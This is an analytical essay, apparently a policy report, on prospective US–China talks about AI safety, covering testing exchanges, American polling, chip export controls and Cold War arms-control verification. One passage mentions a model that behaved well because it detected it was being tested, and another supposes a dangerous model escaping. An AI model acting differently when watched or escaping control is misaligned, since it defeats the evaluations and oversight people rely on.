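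A public audience limits what speakers can usefully say. Nobody should describe an unpatched software flaw at a televised meeting, and a company head has reason to speak in general terms when rivals and investors are listening. The UN Security Council is also unlikely to impose binding limits on the two leading AI powers, since either can veto a resolution.

The choice of forum is part of the dispute. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, an idea the American government has not endorsed. Chinese spokesmen describe the talks with Washington as one path towards that role. Open meetings can put companies on the record and let other countries ask questions, but it is better to tell a rival in private that a dangerous model has escaped.

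### Exchange methods or negotiate limits?

Xiao Qian thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. She would start with narrow subjects of obvious interest to both countries, such as how to test whether a model is dangerous, and with exercises where officials practise responding to an AI accident. Chinese officials would not need to share American beliefs about superintelligence to take part. An American tester might show a Chinese tester how a model had behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, and the exchange would make both better at their work.

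In an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, Americans told Soviet counterparts about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. Better locks did not make Soviet missiles more powerful, but AI testing is harder to separate from AI capability. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains much of what an attacker would want to know, so the two sides might have to exchange methods and general results while keeping the test questions secret.

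Some American critics also worry that China could use the talks to its advantage. Remler says that Washington needs "clear-eyed expectations", and the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins easier terms by pleading that it is behind. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not say that the Chinese government had approved the copying. An exchange of testing methods would have to avoid making such copying easier.

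The strongest objection to stopping at an exchange is that it restrains nobody. If an American company and a Chinese one run the same test and both models fail, each can still release its model for fear that the other will. Trump described this problem when he remarked that guardrails are hard to adopt while competing. It gives each country a good reason not to adopt burdensome limits alone and an equally good reason to negotiate limits that apply to both.

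Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution nevertheless considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of dangerous capability and the best Chinese model scores 70. If both countries froze their models, China would have to accept permanent inferiority. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the American companies at once and let the Chinese ones catch up. Nixon, in a similar position, resisted a ban on multiple-warhead missiles because it would have ended an American lead.

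A ceiling of 120 would be easier to accept, because neither side would have to give anything up immediately. But they would need to agree on what 120 meant and be able to recognise that level before a company passed it. The number might also have to change as new dangers appeared, so a duty on developers could last longer. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could, for instance, agree that no company may release a model until it has passed certain tests, and revise the tests each year.

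Either arrangement would depend on tests that both countries trusted, so even someone who wants firm limits has good reason to begin with Xiao's modest exchange. But the governments might stop there. To prevent this, they could use the first round to set and publish a date for deciding which test results should delay a release.

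## Public opinion and domestic politics on AI in the United States and China

Any limit on AI that American and Chinese negotiators agree on will need support at home. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI developed more slowly, but very few vote on the issue. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, and published surveys of their views on AI are fewer and older.

### What Americans tell pollsters

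In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

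Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for at least three years. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February, before the summer's incidents with AI agents. In July 2023, 72 per cent of 1,001 voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The questions differed, so the fall from 72 to 64 per cent may not reflect a change in opinion.

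Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Politicians could therefore address much of the public's fear through measures against criminals and hostile states, without restricting the companies' race to build more capable models.

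### How the wording changes the answer

Opponents of AI regulation usually argue that it would give China the lead, and poll responses depend heavily on how the pollster presents that argument. Besides Quinnipiac's, four polls have presented it in different ways: Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Change Research survey described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and the Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

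| Reported by | Sample and date | What the poll asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if it might cost the United States its lead? | A majority for stricter regulation |
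| Goddard | Americans, published September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk? | Split |
| CBS News | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Separate questions about pace and about competition | Slow down but don't stop, and develop AI faster than China |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

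The Fox question makes one option sound prudent and the other hasty. In Politico's question, supporting the policy means agreeing to fall behind, and support is lower even though 63 per cent of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's question mentions a slowdown but not China. The samples and dates also differ, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the wording.

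A better test is to ask the same people twice, as America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling project, did in a survey from 2024 or earlier. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14 per cent increase, which presumably means a rise of 14 percentage points from 19 per cent. The argument about China persuaded some people, but two thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest possible development.

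Americans disagree about how much it matters to lead in AI, and many think the United States is behind. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. Respondents who named China as the more advanced country outnumbered those who named the United States by three to one. Someone who thinks China is ahead may understand a question about "falling behind" differently from a Washington official, who probably thinks the United States is ahead.

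The CBS respondents wanted American companies to slow down and also to stay ahead of China. Both are possible if the United States has a large enough lead or if China slows down too, and the second possibility is the best argument negotiators could make to American voters. But 74 per cent of respondents to the New Majority survey, including 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5 per cent of Americans expected AI to improve relations with China.

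None of these surveys described a specific agreement with inspections. They show that distrust of China is common, but not whether good verification would overcome it.

### Why large majorities move few votes

A voter can want stricter AI rules and still choose a candidate for other reasons. In Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026), conducted in September 2026, 38 per cent named prices as the country's most important problem. Democrats led by ten points among likely voters in the race for the House of Representatives. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that month that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the only favourable result for Republicans in that poll.

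Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, but AI is an unlikely reason. *政策轉彎！川普鬆口「願適度監管 AI 」 但有一前提…*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, cites exit polls in which three quarters of voters called the economy poor or not good, and seven in ten of those voted for Democratic House candidates. Two thirds said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy. Trump blamed the war with Iran, petrol prices and his absence from the ballot.

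The president's poor rating on AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many people who dislike a president will say he is handling any given issue badly. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and Strength In Numbers found that 63 per cent disapproved of his presidency as a whole.

Advocacy groups have tried to measure more directly how AI policy affects votes. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that wants AI regulated. In it, 61 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of independents said they would be less inclined to vote for a Democrat in Congress who backed a ban on state AI laws. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a collection of polls by another advocacy group, reports that 76 per cent of voters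 prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. Respondents were judging a candidate on AI alone, whereas voters in an election also weigh other issues.

A large majority can lose to a small minority whose members are more likely to change their votes over the issue. Suppose 80 per cent of voters want stricter AI rules, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over them. A candidate who opposes the rules loses 1.6 per cent of the electorate. If one in ten of the other 20 per cent would switch to her for opposing them, she gains 2 per cent, which is more than she lost.

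Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) describes groups tied to the AI and cryptocurrency industries spending millions of dollars on close races. Leading the Future, a group favouring light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. This spending shows that both sides expect Congress to matter, but it is not evidence that the money decided any race.

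Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May 2026 nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act. But 63 per cent lacked faith in its ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Among Trump's most committed supporters, however, 57 per cent trusted the government to do it.

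### Trump and guardrails

In September 2026 Trump sounded as if he would reject any restraint on AI. He telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had joined him.

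By the end of the month, Trump had reached a voluntary agreement with the AI companies, the White House Accord. It provides for independent evaluations of their models and regular meetings on good practice but adds no binding federal rules, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report. SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, a Czech report, notes that the accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it.

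On 6 November, three days after the midterms, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails". He added that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). When asked, he said he would absolutely work with Democrats who wanted to put AI oversight into law.

Trump had already wanted "some guardrails" in May, and had hesitated for the same reason. The election may therefore not have changed his mind, although the timing fits. His hostility in September looks more like the exception. He was also answering an interviewer who had raised the subject of Democrats, not announcing a policy.

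His apparent readiness to legislate was new in November. The election probably affected his answer by giving Democrats control of the next Congress, since he would need their votes for any AI law, whatever voters' reasons were. Only a correlation links the election result to public fear of AI.

Public opinion also does little to explain the September accord. Most Americans had wanted AI slowed down since at least 2023, but this had not led to such an agreement before. The summer's incidents and the company heads' appeals fit the timing better because they were recent. Long-standing public concern may still have made it harder for Trump to do nothing in response.

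The dispute over state AI laws is a clearer example of domestic opposition blocking a policy. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Even here, fear of AI was only one motive, since several Republican governors objected to the federal government overriding the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, observes that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

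Trump described a different kind of control in the same interview. *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him as claiming that the Justice Department had warned a leading AI executive to "get ready to go to jail", and that the man then "totally" changed what he was doing. Trump did not name the executive, and nobody has publicly confirmed the story. If it is true, a private threat achieved something that the voluntary accord could not. But other companies could not learn from it what the government forbids, and a foreign government could not rely on it.

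Trump's enthusiasm for AI could help him win approval for a limit on it. He calls himself "an AI bull" and says the risk is less real than people claim. Kreps and colleagues' argument about hawkish presidents suggests that senators who fear falling behind would trust a limit from him more than one from a president who had always wanted to slow AI down.

### The fight over chips

While Bessent was preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing, he was in a dispute with the Commerce Department over what to sell to China. American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but mostly did not stop Chinese companies from renting the use of those chips in other countries. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to close this gap. Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, resisted for some time, according to CNN sources cited in the Hindustan Times article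 *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.

On 13 November, Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, on an export control list. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

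Three days later the administration issued the rule on remote access. It takes effect after 90 days and will require data centres outside the United States to get an American licence before selling significant computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries. Lutnick had favoured a softer version, according to *Mano dura con China, guante blanco con Xi*, a column in Argentina's Perfil.

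Members of both parties had been demanding tighter controls long before this. In July 2025 the Republican senator John Kennedy called chip sales to China "a huge mistake", and Senate Democrats wrote to Lutnick to object, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Despite these objections, Trump let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China that August in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent.

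In November 2026, Huang had just resigned from Nvidia amid reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American intelligence suspects the executive of spying for China, which China denies. The news frightened investors and caught Trump's attention. Bessent also wanted to show resolve before meeting Chinese officials in Shenzhen, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China" (2026).

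The scandal best explains why a rule that had been stuck for months appeared within days, although the summit gave Bessent a deadline and the midterms may have weakened Lutnick's side. Public fear of runaway AI does not seem to have played any part. The rule aims to slow Chinese companies and does not restrict American ones, so it should not count as evidence that voters who want AI slowed down are getting their way.

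Trump did not settle the argument between his two secretaries. He said that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up with China", and that both were fine. He also defended the delay over Megaspeed, saying that nobody should insult China just before visiting it.

This makes it hard for Beijing to judge whether the United States will keep a promise. Bessent negotiates on AI and helped write the chip rule, but Commerce enforces it. Rubio or Congress could object if he offered to relax the rule in exchange for a Chinese safety measure, and Lutnick's officials could act slowly if he promised strict enforcement. Schelling's advice about negotiating with tied hands works when the other side can see the constraint, but Chinese negotiators cannot be sure who will win the next argument in the White House.

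They can also choose which part of the administration to deal with. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told a news agency in a report carried by NDTV that Beijing understood that divisions in the administration were driving the new curbs. She advised China to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Trump had a reason to listen, because he asked Xi in Shenzhen to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thought a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republican losses in agricultural states. The same election could therefore make him more willing to cooperate with Beijing on soybeans but less willing to do so on chips.

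On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. A day earlier, a House committee had published records of chip sales approved by the Commerce Department. By 11 May 2026, the department had allowed companies with Chinese ties to buy 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved sales may not all have taken place, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping these chips.

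Congress will probably continue the dispute. Democrats have demanded that Lutnick preserve his records, Republican committee chairmen want testimony from Nvidia and a Commerce official, and Lutnick has agreed to appear before a Senate committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Democratic majority to press for stricter controls in January. Voters who want safer AI and voters who want a tougher China policy may both have supported that majority, but Beijing will see it mainly as a threat to its chip supply.

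### What Chinese surveys can and cannot tell

Chinese respondents express far more confidence in AI than Americans do. In an international study by the accounting firm KPMG, 86 per cent of people in China had confidence in their government to regulate AI, against 49 per cent in the United States, Axios reported in 2023. In 2024 the polling firm Ipsos found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI, against 39 per cent of Americans.

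These figures have limitations. KPMG collected its answers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Self-censorship has probably also raised the 86 per cent figure, since the question was about the government. It is less likely to explain the optimism about useful products, which are a safer subject.

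Chinese optimism about AI, even if real, does not mean that people would resist a limit on it. Someone who likes AI products and trusts the government to regulate them would probably accept a limit that the government announced and defended. High trust leaves leaders free to either promote AI or restrict it, whereas many Americans want AI regulated but do not expect their government to do it well.

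### Growth, jobs and chips in China

Chinese leaders have strong economic reasons to avoid a slowdown in AI development. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and ministries and provinces now have plans that depend on it. A limit on only the most powerful future models might not affect most of these plans, but officials who have promised growth from AI would want to be sure of that before agreeing to it.

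Concern about jobs creates pressure in the opposite direction. Unemployment among 16-to-24-year-olds in China who were not studying reached 18.9 per cent in August 2025. That December, the Beijing labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators had ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over his job. By publicising it, officials signalled that they did not want employers to use AI as an excuse for mass layoffs. This concern could lead to protection for workers, as it might in the United States, without making the Chinese government more willing to limit the most dangerous systems.

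Trump's claim that China "has no guardrails" is wrong. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. When his interviewer said that a totalitarian state is a guardrail, Trump agreed that in China whatever Xi says goes. But much of China's regulatory system is meant to control political content, so a company could comply with it and still build an agent that breaks into foreign computers. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, which shows at least some concern beyond censorship.

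National pride matters most over chips. Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, the home of Huawei, which China hopes will catch up with Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for their market. Yet the American licence records include approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The companies apparently still wanted American chips, although the state wanted them to manage without. Chinese ministries may have a dispute like the one between the US Treasury and Commerce departments, but their ministers will not discuss it publicly.

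An agreement that traded easier access to American chips for limits on Chinese AI would put these interests in conflict. Alibaba would gain, Huawei might lose customers, and nationalists could call the agreement a surrender. As with the military threats that Quek and Johnston studied, Beijing would probably find a safety measure easier to accept if Washington had not publicly demanded it. According to Yeni Şafak, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry described the AI dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, so Beijing would probably also insist that any limit apply equally to both countries.

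Beijing has so far mixed threats with restraint. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after the November chip rule, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Public anger about chips would explain the threats, but so would ordinary bargaining over the controls, and no published evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

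### Who could block a limit, and who could punish its absence

The people who could stop an agreement sometimes differ from those who would hold a leader responsible for failing to reach one. The Chinese entries below are partly inference, because outsiders see little of how these groups argue.

| Group | Could it block a limit on AI? | Could it punish a leader for having none? |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Yes, by rejecting a treaty or passing a conflicting law | Yes, through hearings, budgets and legislation |
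| US government departments | They can delay or weaken it, as Commerce did with chip controls | Hardly |
| US AI companies | They can lobby, fund candidates and withhold information | They can embarrass a president by publicly asking for rules |
| US voters | Rarely, on this issue alone | Yes, if an accident made AI a leading issue |
| Chinese party leadership | Yes | In principle, though Xi controls most of his colleagues' careers |
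| Chinese ministries and security services | They can probably delay it and restrict inspections | Unlikely |
| Chinese technology companies | They can lobby, but the state can overrule them | No |
| Chinese public | Not directly | Only through protest, most plausibly over jobs or a visible accident |

In the United States, opponents can block a limit on AI more easily than voters can punish a president for not having one. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, and an industry with money and an interest in the details can usually get some of them on its side. A majority of the public wants slower development, but those people have mostly based their votes on prices. An executive agreement would avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, but the next president could abandon it.

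The movement against nuclear testing could point parents to a concrete danger, because fallout was measurable in milk. The nearest equivalents for AI so far are job losses and data centres' enormous electricity use. AP-NORC's respondents ranked protecting workers about as high as keeping AI under human control, and data centres featured in major midterm races. Congress could satisfy many of these voters by helping workers and setting rules about who pays for power stations, without ever voting on how powerful a model may be.

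In China, Xi could probably accept a limit on AI without much open resistance, so American negotiators mainly need to know what drawbacks he thinks it would have. He is also unlikely to face punishment for refusing one. An accident could change that if it closed hospitals or emptied bank accounts, because censors cannot easily persuade people that their savings are safe. But censors could hide that a Chinese company's AI had caused the damage, and citizens who did not know this would have no reason to demand a limit on it.

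## After an agreement: what rivals are told and what the public is told

A government can tell a rival things that it keeps from its own citizens. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases that ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter. A rival needs such access to judge whether the other side is keeping the agreement. Citizens need information for other reasons, such as deciding whether the agreement was wise or protecting themselves after an accident. A government may have good reasons to inform only one of these audiences, but it can also use them as an excuse to avoid embarrassment.

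### How much an inspector can safely see

States that distrust each other could save a lot of money by agreeing not to build weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can allow inspections. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

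In their model, one state can secretly try to arm in each round while the other watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will not cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the state would gain from the new weapon, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying.

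In an invented example, an attempt to build a banned weapon costs a state 4 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 100, while the agreement is worth 40. Before counting the risk of losing the agreement, cheating gains the state 16 on average, so it will comply only if cheating carries at least a 40 per cent chance of that loss. Rivals will learn of any successful attempt, so monitors have to catch at least 25 per cent of failed ones. If the weapon were worth 200, they would have to catch 87.5 per cent. If any access that lets monitors catch more than 60 per cent also shows the rival how to win a war, the states can ban the weapon worth 100 but not the one worth 200.

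Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The obstruction made it look as if Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

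They also think that domestic politics obstructs arms control mainly because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Senate votes suggest that this is overstated. Twenty-six senators voted against New START, which had detailed inspections, but none voted against the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspection system of its own.

### From missile silos to data centres

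SALT I avoided the problem by limiting things that satellites could photograph. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner for SALT compliance, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor from outside. Neither country had to admit inspectors, but the agreement did not limit warheads. Later treaties let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, though the host country could cover them to hide how they were made.

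Satellites can photograph a large AI data centre, as they can a missile silo. The photographs can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so governments face the general dilemma of how to limit the military ones without losing the civilian ones. To find out how a data centre is being used, an inspector might need records of what the chips had been doing, which could reveal a company's training methods or its customers' business.

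Full access to an AI model would be riskier than access to a missile base, because an inspector could copy the model. Governments could therefore agree more easily to count chips at declared sites than to open their best models to each other. Like the covers over warheads, a device could limit what inspectors learn by reporting only whether a company had used more computing power than the agreement allowed. Both governments would have to trust the device, though each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

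Coe and Vaynman would expect inspections to be easier in a country where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites. American data centres partly fit that description, although some of their owners also work for the armed forces. A more secretive government has more to lose from the same inspection. Graybeal said that Soviet leaders treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up, and Chinese negotiators may take a similar view.

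### A commission that worked in private

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about the SALT I agreements. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The rules required the commission to meet in private and to publish nothing about its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Press announcements gave little more than the dates and places of meetings.

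The rule bound the commission but not the two governments. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the negotiating record clearly showed that neither commissioner could stop his own government from publishing. American officials also informed several committees of Congress about any understandings the commission reached. The committee heard Graybeal in secret on 25 September 1979 and published an edited transcript six weeks later, so the public learned a good deal about the commission's work, but later than its elected representatives did.

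One dispute settled there began in 1973, when American analysts found that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of an unfamiliar design. SALT I banned new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, so silos meant for such missiles would have broken the agreement. Soviet officials replied that the silos were protected posts for controlling launches. The two sides kept discussing them while American intelligence collected more evidence, and in early 1977 the United States accepted the explanation and closed the matter.

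Soviet officials also used the commission to complain that American shelters over some silos blocked their satellites' view. Crews had used these shelters, which covered about 2,700 square feet, while working on the silos since 1973. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

Graybeal thought privacy helped because the two sides could examine something ambiguous before outsiders declared it a violation. The press sometimes got such things wrong. After American satellites recorded strange events in 1975, several articles accused the Soviet Union of blinding the satellites, perhaps with lasers. American analysts concluded that a series of large fires along broken gas pipelines had caused the events.

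This evidence comes mostly from officials who had worked in the commission and spoke during the debate over SALT II, when they had reason to stress the commission's successes. The commission also could not fill gaps in the agreements. The United States complained in 1975 about the size of a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, but Soviet negotiators had never accepted the American definition of a "heavy" missile, so the missile did not violate SALT I. The two countries agreed on a definition in SALT II.

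### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Private discussion worked much less well when one side was lying. The Soviet radar found near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 broke the ABM Treaty's rule that early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards. American officials raised the radar in the commission but made no progress. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, complained that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", whereas "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

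President Reagan's administration was already turning to open accusation. According to a 1983 press report on Papers Past, the administration was reluctant to use the commission and had leaked some of its charges instead. In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on seven suspected violations (published summary, Reagan Library 1984). The report concluded that the radar "almost certainly" broke the ABM Treaty, but it described the evidence on three of the seven issues as ambiguous. The public therefore heard accusations that the government could not firmly prove.

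On 24 December 1986, while Moscow was still denying the violation, Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. In the note, which George Washington University has published, he also wrote that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations. Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet legislature almost three years later. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That may be true of the earlier years, but Katayev's note shows that at least one civilian official knew by the end of 1986.

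The lie damaged trust beyond the ABM Treaty. Reagan argued in his report that a known violation makes people suspect others that nobody has found, and the Los Angeles Times wrote that the radar had made Washington wary of signing new agreements. When Shevardnadze confessed, a senior State Department official said that honesty about such matters increased American confidence. American accusations had kept the radar in the news for six years, but Gorbachev's wish for further agreements probably contributed at least as much to the admission.

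### When publicity weakens a rule

Even a true accusation can do harm if it persuades other governments to stop obeying the rule. Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why this might happen in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. A government that learns many others are cheating may conclude that few respect the rule and that it would face few consequences for breaking it. If it learns that a neighbour is building a bomb, it may want one to defend itself.

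Suppose a government values obeying a ban on nuclear weapons at 10 and having its own bomb at 6. The bomb would be worth another 8 if its neighbour had one. If the government is certain that its neighbour has a bomb, it builds one too, because 14 is more than 10. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance, its own bomb is worth 8.4, so it continues to obey. It builds if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent.

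A well-informed power that wants to protect the ban should therefore publicise a violation unless the violator would continue anyway and other governments would follow its example. Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with declassified American documents about secret nuclear programmes after 1967. They found that American leaders concealed programmes they thought irreversible when they feared that exposure would lead other states to build weapons.

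In July 1969 Kissinger advised President Nixon that the United States might have to settle for keeping Israel's nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact. Israel has never confirmed that it has them. Its neighbours suspected that it did, but Arab leaders who wanted to avoid an expensive arms race could ignore a suspicion more easily than an announcement.

Hiding violations to protect a rule can weaken the rule if other governments find out. In the example, the second government obeys the ban because it thinks its neighbour probably has no bomb. If it discovers that Washington has hidden several earlier violations, it may raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbour has a bomb above 50 per cent and start building its own, even if the neighbour has obeyed the ban. Carnegie and Carson accept that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in the whole system.

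Sometimes a government wants to expose a violation but fears exposing its spies too. Carnegie and Carson (2017) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation can help if it can act on secret information without revealing its source. They study the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Until 1991, its inspectors visited only the facilities that states chose to declare and had never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious site.

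According to Carnegie and Carson, governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall may have other causes too, because the Cold War ended and the agency gained stronger inspection powers around the same time. Relying on shared intelligence also gives influence to countries with good spies, since they choose which suspicions to pass on. Other members have to trust conclusions that rest partly on evidence they cannot see.

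### Warnings about nuclear accidents

A government has more reason to be frank about an accident if silence could start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

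The accidents agreement of September 1971 specified some of what the two governments had to tell each other. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if either could create such a risk. The hotline was the main way to send urgent notices, and the Standing Consultative Commission dealt with how the agreement worked in practice. In 1975 and 1976 the commission negotiated a further protocol to speed up the notices.

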